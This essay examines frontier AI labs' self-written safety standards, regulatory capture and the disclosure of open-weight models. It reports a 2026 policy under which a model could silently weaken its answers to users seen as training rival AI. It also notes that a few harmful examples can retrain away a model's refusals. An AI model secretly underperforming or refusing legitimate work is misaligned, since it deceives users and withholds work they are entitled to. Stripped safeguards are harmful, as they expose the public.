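# Safety standards written by leading AI labs and the restriction of open knowledge

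## What the labs' standards are and what is meant by open knowledge

The few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models also write the safety rules they follow when building and releasing them. In 2026 the largest of these companies began to propose rules for the rest of the industry. Critics object that firms should not set standards on their own terms, especially standards that would close off the open research and freely downloadable models from which they and their rivals learned. Defenders answer that some AI abilities are dangerous enough to justify restricting who gets them, and that the companies building the models know the most about those abilities.

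### Labs, standards and thresholds

A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models. The three at the centre of the dispute are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that these three held almost 90% of a $37 billion market for business customers at the end of 2025. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which its estimate puts first, at 40%.)

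"Frontier" also has a narrower meaning in policy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The paper uses "could" because many precautions make sense only before anyone knows what a model can do. It also concedes that its definition of a frontier model is too loose to put into a law.

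A *safety standard* is a stated requirement for testing, limiting or overseeing a model to prevent it from causing serious harm. A *security standard* is a stated requirement for protecting a model's weights, code and systems from theft or misuse. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy that matches dangerous abilities to safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

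All three rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the evaluation group METR, compares the three documents. One threshold it includes, from Anthropic's policy of October 2024, is reached when a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic must then have protections against misuse by the model's users and against theft of the weights by criminals and other non-state groups. Whether these safeguards are required depends on the test result, and although the frameworks mention outside oversight, the company that writes the threshold mostly also runs the test and interprets the result.

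A *standards body* drafts common technical requirements and may test whether firms comply. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision.

### Four layers of open knowledge

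*Open knowledge* means research, methods, safety findings, data and model weights that anyone may obtain and build on. People who argue about restricting it often mean different things by it, so it helps to divide it into four layers.

The oldest layer of open knowledge is research and training methods, which include papers, code and know-how about building models. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and every frontier lab has used it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026) complains that the universities that made many of the founding breakthroughs now have almost no access to the leading systems built on them.

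Model weights are the kind of open knowledge now in the news. A developer who publishes a model's weights lets anyone run and modify it. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these *open-weight* models need specialised hardware, others fit on a personal device, and most of the capable ones are now Chinese. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian says scientists prize open-weight models because they can alter and study them far more freely than closed ones. This freedom also creates the safety problem, because a user with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

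Another layer consists of safety findings and tests, including the results of experiments on what models do, reports of incidents, and the test questions themselves. The last layer is subject knowledge that is hazardous in itself, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily or where a widely used program has an unrepaired flaw. Much of this knowledge is older than AI and is in journals and databases.

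An argument for closing one of these layers may not apply to another, because each argument rests on different facts. The case for withholding weights rests largely on the fact that publication is irreversible. Hassabis wants the standards body to keep some test questions secret so that labs cannot tune their models to pass, which is a good reason to hide the questions but not the results. A software flaw is most dangerous until the maker repairs it and users install the repair, so the case for keeping it secret has a time limit. The case for withholding instructions for making a pathogen has no such limit. A published training method does not give anyone a weapon by itself. Its readers still need the computing power to use it, and Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Anyone arguing for secrecy here would have to show that the method brings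 people who should not have a dangerous model appreciably closer to having one.

An episode from June 2026 shows how easily a restriction can spread from one layer to another. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently weaken its model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system, and that it reversed course after researchers protested. Refusing to help with AI research restricts methods, not hazardous subject knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that automated AI research is one of four risks that call for testing, because it could speed up the other three. But this argument has more steps that could fail than the one about biological weapons, and evidence about pathogens does not establish those steps.

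The layers overlap. A model learns biology from its training data, so publishing its weights also publishes some of that biology, in a form people can query. A detailed safety report can also serve as instructions for the attack it describes. The overlap means only that each restriction has to be justified separately.

### Where the ladder comes from

Critics often accuse the labs of "pulling up the ladder". The image comes from the German economist Friedrich List, who argued in *National System of Political Economy* (1841) that less developed economies such as Germany's needed protective tariffs while their young industries grew. Britain had built up its own manufacturing and shipping with tariffs and navigation laws, then recommended free trade to everyone else. List compared this to climbing to the top and kicking away the ladder.

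In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) applied the phrase to rich countries in general. According to Chang, Britain protected its industries heavily from the 1720s until about 1860, and the United States was the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, so its firms could take foreign inventions freely. Yet when Chang wrote, rich countries were pressing poor ones to open their markets and enforce strong patents.

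In *6 months to live for open models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that Anthropic is pulling up the ladder by restricting competitors' access to its technology in the name of safety. A writer in The American Conservative also sees in the company an "obvious desire to pull up the ladder behind itself". The ladder here is open knowledge: the Transformer paper, decades of university research, and the text people put on the open web, which the labs used to train their models.

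The comparison with List is loose. The country he described rose through protection and then urged free trade on others, whereas the labs rose through openness and, if the critics are right, now argue for protection. Chang's patent example fits better, since the countries that developed early also drew freely on other people's knowledge. In all these cases, latecomers face a rule that the leader never had to obey. But the stakes differ, because a German tariff on cotton cloth put nobody's life at risk and a model that helps with a weapon might. A lab can therefore apply a double standard and still be right that the next developer would be dangerous.

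### Who drafts, whom it binds, who checks, who loses access

Much of the debate conflates four questions: who drafts a standard, who must follow it, who checks compliance, and who loses access because of it.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued in September 2026 that the real dispute is over who writes the rules, who has a say in them and whom they serve. At present each lab writes its own framework, which binds only that lab. Amodei would bind any developer whose model passes a threshold of computing power. Hassabis would base the threshold on benchmark scores and exempt any model that falls below it, including those of most start-ups and universities.

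The lab, an industry body or someone independent of both could do the checking. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license verification organisations outside the labs. A small federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates some models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

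People may lose access even if the rule does not bind them. For example, no proposal would require a start-up that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals to submit its own small model for testing. But if the developer of the underlying model may no longer publish new versions, the start-up loses the improvements that, as Lambert points out, products built on open models depend on. Exempting small firms therefore addresses the concern about whom the rule binds, but not the concern about access or Gomez's complaint about drafting.

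### The two positions

Some critics argue that firms should not write the rules for their own industry. A company that drafts a standard can choose requirements that it already meets and its rivals cannot afford. Economists call the result *regulatory capture*, meaning that regulation serves the interests of the firms it is meant to regulate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that the leading labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process demands, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Konwinski also argues that medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could find mistakes and point them out, and that fewer people can do this for AI when only those inside a few companies can see the frontier. Some who hold this view have a stake in it, most plainly Gomez, whose company, Cohere, competes with the three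 labs.

Others argue that some abilities are too dangerous to give to everyone, and that rules written without the labs would miss the danger. Anderljung and colleagues argued early on that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that a model's safeguards can be lost once it spreads. Amodei argues that regulators often lack the information to decide well, and that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while overlooking the real risks. By 2026, Amodei judged that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown the risks were real, and that binding rules were due. Amodei also has a stake as the head of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

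A person can consistently believe that the weights of a certain model should stay private and that its maker should not be the one to decide. Several of the people quoted here come close to this position. Anderljung and colleagues treated the spread of dangerous models as a central problem and also wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, and Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs". Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, which goes further than a lab's own promise.

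### A short chronology

- **2023.** Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December.
- **2024.** In May, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind. Google DeepMind released its own the same month.
- **2025.** California passed SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act, which require large developers to disclose their safety procedures. Anthropic supported both.
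- **June and July 2026.** Amodei called for compulsory testing by third parties, and Hassabis for a standards body. Washington twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to new frontier models. After the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American performance, dozens of companies, among them OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against restricting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, in a letter that the programmer Simon Willison described.
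- **September 2026.** OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three hope to launch it by early 2027 and without government oversight, people familiar with the plan told The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

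### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Economic theory can identify when an established firm gains from strict rules, though a rule that benefits the firm may also be a good one. Theories of disclosure can identify when withholding a fact protects more people than it harms. To judge whether the labs' own rules restrain them, researchers can examine the frameworks, their later revisions, and the laws that followed. Interviews, lobbying records and market figures provide evidence about who pushed for which rule and who profited. Older industries that wrote their own standards, and scientists who held back findings, provide cases with known outcomes, but these cases differ from AI in ways that may matter.

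None of that measures the danger, which researchers study through experiments, mainly *uplift trials*. These compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. A trial can show whether a model adds anything to what people could already do with a search engine and a library, but only for the tasks and people in the trial. Evidence of what happens in the world after a lab restricts a model or publishes its weights has to come from watching actual releases, where many other things change at the same time.

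## Economic theory: what happens when established firms write the rules

### How an industry acquires its own regulation

Economists once explained regulation mainly as the government's way of correcting market failures. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, treated it as a product that the state supplies and industries demand. The state can supply it because only the state can compel people, and industries demand it when they would profit from the state compelling others. Later writers called the result regulatory capture, a phrase Stigler did not use in the article.

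*George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, lists four things an industry can obtain through regulation: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules that hinder substitutes or favour complementary products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are less attractive to existing firms because newcomers arrive to share them, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gain with the existing firms. Even without a ban on new firms, a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement, makes entry relatively more expensive.

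In this theory, firms win even though voters outnumber them because a bad rule harms each voter too little to justify the effort of finding out about it, while a handful of firms have a great deal at stake and pay people to follow every draft. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this argument to AI and concludes that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson therefore favors writing few new rules and leaving most harms to general law, such as liability for injury and fraud.

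Firms can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of several other channels, including "revolving doors" between agency and industry, lobbying through information, coercive pressure, and influence over committees. Information probably matters most for AI. An official who cannot test a frontier model has to rely on what the lab chooses to show, so the lab can influence the official even if every document it supplies is accurate. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, add what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's views so fully that they advance its agenda while believing they serve the public.

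All these channels require a regulator outside the industry. Labs that drafted the standards themselves, and funded and ran the standards body, would not need them. Such a body would also lack a check that the economist Sam Peltzman added to Stigler's theory in 1976. He argued that an official who needs support from consumers as well as firms will not give the industry everything it wants.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Stigler found that American states set tighter limits on truck weights where railway hauls were short and trucks competed most with trains. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long hauls may simply have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so regulators who cared only about safety could have set the same limits. Stigler himself called his results on occupational licensing "not robust". Peltzman, quoted in Conversable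 Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), judged that the theory fits trucking and licensing but does not easily explain the environmental and other "social" regulation that spread from the 1970s. Industries fought much of that regulation. Moss and Carpenter think that firms now push to weaken rules more often than they push for barriers to entry.

AI safety standards belong partly to each type. Their stated purpose is safety, but a test that developers must pass before releasing a model also limits who can enter the market. A lab could gain from a standard that is too lenient for all developers, or from one that is harder for its competitors to meet.

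### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can try to drive out a competitor by selling below cost, but it loses money on every sale until the competitor fails, and the competitor may outlast it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a less risky method, making the rival's business more expensive to run. This can be profitable even if the rival stays in the market, because a firm would rather compete with a high-cost rival than a low-cost one. Regulation can serve this purpose, since a rule may cost its sponsor little and its rivals a lot. A firm may therefore be backing a rule to hurt its rivals even if it has to obey the rule too.

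Some economists doubted that this happens often. The Cato Institute's *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* argued that such theories were no sounder than the theories of below-cost selling that most economists had by then rejected. That objection is stronger against private tactics, which a rival can often work around, than against a legal duty, which the state enforces as long as the law stands.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

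In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the coalition behind laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from them because the legal shops were closed on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to act, and the bootleggers had money to spend on making sure they did. Yandle argued that a rule with both kinds of supporter is more likely to pass and to last.

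In an AI lab, the Baptist and the bootlegger may work for the same company, or be the same person. Suppose a lab's safety researchers sincerely propose ten measures, and the company publicly endorses the four it can meet most cheaply. Nobody has lied, and each of the four may reduce risk, but the list still suits the lab's costs better than someone else's list would. Experts also tend to recommend what they know how to do. A lab that has built a large security department will honestly regard having one as part of being safe, and a start-up of thirty people will fail that standard however careful it is.

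An outsider therefore cannot infer much about whom a rule will favour from its supporters' sincerity, or about whether the rule is good from their self-interest. Bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, for example, but that does not show whether the bans were good policy.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a rule makes every developer, whatever its size, spend $20 million a year on testing, security and paperwork. Before the rule, three firms each keep 25% of their revenue as profit. The profits below leave out any gain from weaker competition.

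| Annual revenue | Rule's cost as share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit under the rule | Profit if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | $5 billion | $4.98 billion | $4.98 billion |
| $500 million | 4% | $125 million | $105 million | $105 million |
| $50 million | 40% | $12.5 million | −$7.5 million | $12.5 million |

At its present size, the smallest firm loses money under the rule unless its profit margin exceeds 40%. But investors sometimes fund years of losses in the hope of growth, so the decision to enter the market depends on profits and costs over the firm's whole life. The firm stays out if its expected compliance costs exceed its expected profits before those costs, both discounted to present value.

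The largest firm gains only if weaker competition brings it more than $20 million a year in extra profit. At a 25% margin, that takes $80 million in extra sales, or 0.4% of its revenue. A price rise of 0.1% would also do it, provided no customers left. Keeping out the smallest firm would not be enough, because even if all its customers moved to the largest firm, their $50 million would yield $12.5 million in profit, which is less than the rule costs. Evidence that a rule would keep out start-ups therefore does not by itself show that the largest firm profits from it. The largest firm gains if the rule keeps out two such entrants, keeps out one that would have grown, or holds back the $500 million rival.

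But if the largest firm already spends the $20 million to follow its own safety framework, the rule adds nothing to its costs, and any sales it gains as a result leave it better off. A frontier lab is in roughly this position when its voluntary policy becomes law.

An exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million lets the smallest firm enter on the same terms as before the rules. The middle firm, the closest thing the largest firm has to a serious rival, still pays 4% of its revenue, forty times the largest firm's share. The exemption also penalises growth. A firm just under the line makes about $125 million in profit, and after crossing it must reach $580 million in revenue to make that much again. Some firms would stay below the line or sell to a bigger company. A charge in proportion to revenue would avoid this, but only for costs that firms can share, such as a common testing agency.

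Exempting firms by revenue also has a safety problem, because a small company can release a dangerous model. Exempting models by ability, as Hassabis proposes, addresses this, but a small firm whose model exceeds the threshold then pays the full 40%. Market data is needed to tell whether real compliance costs follow this pattern.

### Where in the chain a rule falls

The example treats AI firms as rivals, but many are also suppliers and customers. A lab builds a general-purpose model, and another company adapts it for hospitals or banks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when a safety rule falls on one of these companies or on both. They call the lab the generalist and the adapting company the specialist. Their game runs as follows:

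1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the technology up to some level of safety and pays for it.
4. The specialist raises the safety further, or leaves it alone, and pays for what it adds.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms divide as agreed. If either firm walked away earlier, both get nothing.

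In the simplest version, safety is all the firms choose, and a safer product earns more. Call the generalist's safety level β₀, the final level β₁ and the generalist's share of revenue δ. The generalist's payoff is δrβ₁ − c₀β₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Here r sets how much revenue safety brings, and c₀ and c₁ set how much it costs. Because the costs are squared, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Laufer and colleagues work through the case where r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. If the firms split the revenue evenly, the outcomes are:

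| Minimum safety level | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the rule makes the product slightly less safe than it would be without one. Without a rule, a generalist that spent nothing on safety would end up with a poor product, because the specialist would raise safety only to 0.25. When the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop spending on safety and still share the revenue from a product at that level. The specialist then does all the safety work and barely breaks even.

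Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind exists for every revenue split that gives both firms a share. A minimum can backfire only if it is below the safety level the firms would have reached without regulation. In their calculations, the range of harmful rules widens as the generalist lab's share of revenue grows, so the danger is greatest where that lab has the stronger bargaining position.

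When the rule binds both firms, safety doubles and both earn more. Without a regulator, they could agree on those levels but would not keep to them. The specialist moves last, and by then it does better by adding less safety than it promised. The generalist foresees this and adds less too. A legal minimum makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues show that, for any split that gives both firms a share, setting both minimums slightly above the unregulated levels leaves both firms better off. They suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

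A purely selfish lab could therefore want a safety rule without wanting to shut anyone out. But the model includes no rival labs, new entrants or members of the public harmed by accidents, so it cannot show whether a rule would keep competitors out. Critics should still look out for one kind of rule in the model, which places duties on the companies that adapt models and none on the labs. Amodei and Hassabis propose the reverse, placing the duties on developers of frontier models. In another of Laufer and colleagues' examples, with one generalist and three specialists, a rule on the generalist alone made all three products slightly safer.

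### Why a careful lab might need a common rule

Competition between labs gives them a further reason to want rules. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies racing to bring a new AI ability to market. A company that skips precautions moves faster but risks a disaster. In one case, it moves one and a half times as fast, with a 60% risk. Leaving aside short-term income and regulators, two careful companies earn 49 each in the model's units, and two careless ones earn 30 each. A careful company that meets a careless one ends up at −1, because it has paid for its precautions and lost the race. Both companies would do better if both were careful, but a company facing a careless rival does better by being careless too.

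The best reply to the charge of raising rivals' costs is that, in a race between labs, a safety rule has to bind the rivals too, since a careful lab bound alone would lose the market to a careless one. A lab would therefore ask the government to impose costs on its competitors whether it wanted to shut them out or to be careful and stay in business.

People outside the race have even more at stake. A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the income from it, while much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that the cost could exceed what a developer can pay. That weakens Dickinson's case for relying on general law, because the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter a firm that would go bankrupt before it had compensated the victims. An agreement among the labs would not be enough either, since companies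 bargaining with one another have little reason to consider harm to third parties.

Someone must decide what careful AI development means in practice, and the labs know the most about that. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access. They contrast AI with nuclear power, which came out of the military and which the government at first understood better than industry did. Amodei objects to detailed early laws because of the same gap in knowledge. Moss and Carpenter describe a related argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. In very complex fields, a regulator who pursues the public interest may still write rules that appear to favour industry, because the necessary information comes from industry. The public may be better off with those rules than with a ban or no regulation.

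Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They recommend that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as requiring that a system be safe and secure, and let developers work out how to comply. Regulators and third parties would monitor developers closely while the state developed its own expertise and moved towards specific rules. The earlier paper by Anderljung and colleagues likewise treated regulatory capture as a danger of regulating frontier AI.

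Broad principles can put newcomers at a disadvantage because they leave a company unsure what will count as compliance. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with this uncertainty. A lab with a large legal department can, but a small firm might prefer a list of specific requirements whose cost it could estimate in advance.

The labs' expertise justifies having them supply information and propose methods, but not letting them vote on the standard or judge whether they have met it. Officials depend on the labs because they lack this expertise, which also makes it hard for them to notice when a lab leaves something out.

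### How to pay the people who check

In 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" as a way to regulate AI when officials lack the expertise to do it themselves. The government would set targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. Competition should then push the regulators to invent better tests.

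Bova and colleagues find that this depends on how the government pays private regulators. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. A regulator that invests catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in their main case, while one that doesn't invest catches none. Companies see the regulator's choice before deciding whether to act safely, and some do so only if it has invested.

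Suppose the government pays a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. A good regulator deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. In the long run, the bounty has almost no effect on anyone's behaviour.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" payments instead. The government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers an unsafe company that the regulator missed. If bad regulators detect no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator. Many but not all regulators then pay that cost, and far fewer companies take reckless risks. Very large payments do harm, because regulators keep slowing companies down even where society would gain from faster progress. If the government checked companies itself with equally good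 methods, it would deter more unsafe behaviour but also over-regulate more when risks were low.

Vigilant payments work only if the government can itself find what private regulators missed, so the scheme cannot wholly replace public expertise. If an industry body operated without government oversight, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly want, nobody could take the money back. Bova and colleagues also expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. They discuss regulatory capture but do not model it. They argue that a company would find it harder to collude with many competing regulators than with one, a protection that a single standards body would not offer. They also warn that a captured system may be worse than none, because people who would otherwise act may not see the danger.

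### What it takes to show capture

Even a rule that an industry has shaped in its own favor may be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when the rule does less good than it could but still leaves the public better off than no rule would, and strong when it leaves the public worse off. Suppose, in another invented example, that a rule prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $2 billion. If the industry's influence wastes another $3 billion, the public is still $5 billion ahead and should want the rule improved. If it wastes $9 billion, the public loses $1 billion and should want the rule repealed. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

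Every rule favours somebody, so the fact that a firm benefits from a rule does not show that the firm arranged it. In 1927 the American radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and scholars long treated this as a favour to existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found no evidence that the broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

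Carpenter and Moss observe, according to Wallach's review of their book, that most people who allege capture never try to establish a well-specified causal claim. By their stricter definition, a critic of an AI standard would have to show what the public interest required, how the standard departs from it in the labs' favour, and that the labs' own actions caused the departure. Economic theory gives the critic reason to examine fixed costs, requirements the labs already meet, duties that fall only on the labs' customers, and checkers whom the labs choose and pay. But it cannot show that the labs have captured any particular proposal, because a lab trying to block rivals and a lab trying to escape a reckless race could ask for the same rule. To tell these motives apart, an investigator would need to know which clauses each lab asked for and which it resisted, especially where safety would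 have cost the lab money.

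## Theory of disclosure: when withholding knowledge reduces harm

A rule that suits the labs may still protect the public if it keeps dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it. That depends on who would otherwise get the knowledge, how soon they would find it anyway, and what defenders could have done with it.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) used the term for risks that arise when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. Several kinds matter for AI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because a capable group that learns only that a fission bomb is possible knows the work is worth starting. An attention hazard arises when people single out one dangerous method among the many already published, which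 saves an attacker the trouble of choosing.

A lab that announces it is withholding a model because of the model's capabilities keeps the data private but spreads the idea and draws attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. For example, *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom's hazards also include the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property. In this sense, a lab can truthfully call its training methods hazardous to share even if sharing them would harm only its own sales. To justify a restriction on public grounds, the lab has to point to harm to others.

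Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge may far exceed the harm. He also thought that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a dangerous finding can help both people who would misuse it and people who would stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the factors that determine which side gains more.

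Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have made the discovery themselves, or if they could not use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone differs for each part of an AI publication. A new scientific insight helps strong research groups, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

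The right disclosure policy depends on which attackers are most likely. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2018) argues that if they are a few sophisticated groups, researchers can share an easy discovery widely, since those groups probably have it already and defenders may not. Publishing even an easy discovery is risky if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have made it themselves.

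Defenders gain from a publication if it tells them something new, an effective remedy exists, and they can get people to adopt it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may well find the flaw even if no one publishes it. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the software's maker first and publish later.

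Learning how to make a virus more dangerous, however, does not give anyone a vaccine, and some viruses resist vaccination for decades. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. Physical locks are also hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems building by building. Knowing how to make nuclear weapons hardly helps anyone defend against them, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

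Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already exploited people's trust in a familiar voice by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone.

Models that find software flaws complicate this contrast. Publishing a flaw prompts its repair, but publishing the weights of such a model gives both attackers and defenders a tool for finding many flaws. The result depends on whether defenders use it first, including on the neglected systems of small organisations.

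Shevlane and Dafoe weighed only the effects on security. They left out the wider benefits of open science, which could justify publishing something that makes attacks slightly easier.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer worried about harm might publish only part of a model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that this works badly for practical know-how, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for harm as well as good. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. Anyone who found substitute code online had the full chatbot.

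Shevlane's alternative relies on the fact that people can use a model without having a copy of its file. The developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets people use the model over the internet. It can then vet users, refuse some requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. Even if websites stop hosting the file, users can pass copies to one another, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Tse, Galeev and colleagues report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a small number of harmful training examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, wrote the framework together.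 Retraining the largest models takes costly hardware and expertise, which rules out most amateurs, but a single professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

When the danger is uncertain, waiting keeps the choice open, because published knowledge cannot be withdrawn. This is a good argument for delay only if somebody is gathering evidence in the meantime. A closed model is not automatically safe, because users find ways around the controls on hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want any comparison between open and closed release to examine how well the closed model's safeguards work.

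### Marginal risk in six steps

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing tools and sources. An open model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds almost none, even if its answers look alarming. Kapoor and colleagues divide assessing this risk into six steps and work through two examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
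|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states search programs for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already use automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist; one bot made over 100,000 such images |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and repair what they find; some companies pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can remove the images, but the software is already widespread |
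| Added risk from open models | No known case of attackers succeeding with them | Users can tune a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use it; there are real victims |
| Ease of defending against the added risk | Fairly easy, since models also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not shift the balance dramatically | Models already in circulation will remain open to misuse whatever safeguards later ones have |

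They judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second, although both involve open weights. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make the studies wrong.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024, and the last row of the table shows what could overturn it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped write the paper, returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They noted that defenders had coped with earlier automated tools, but accepted that AI might again upset the balance between attack and defence.

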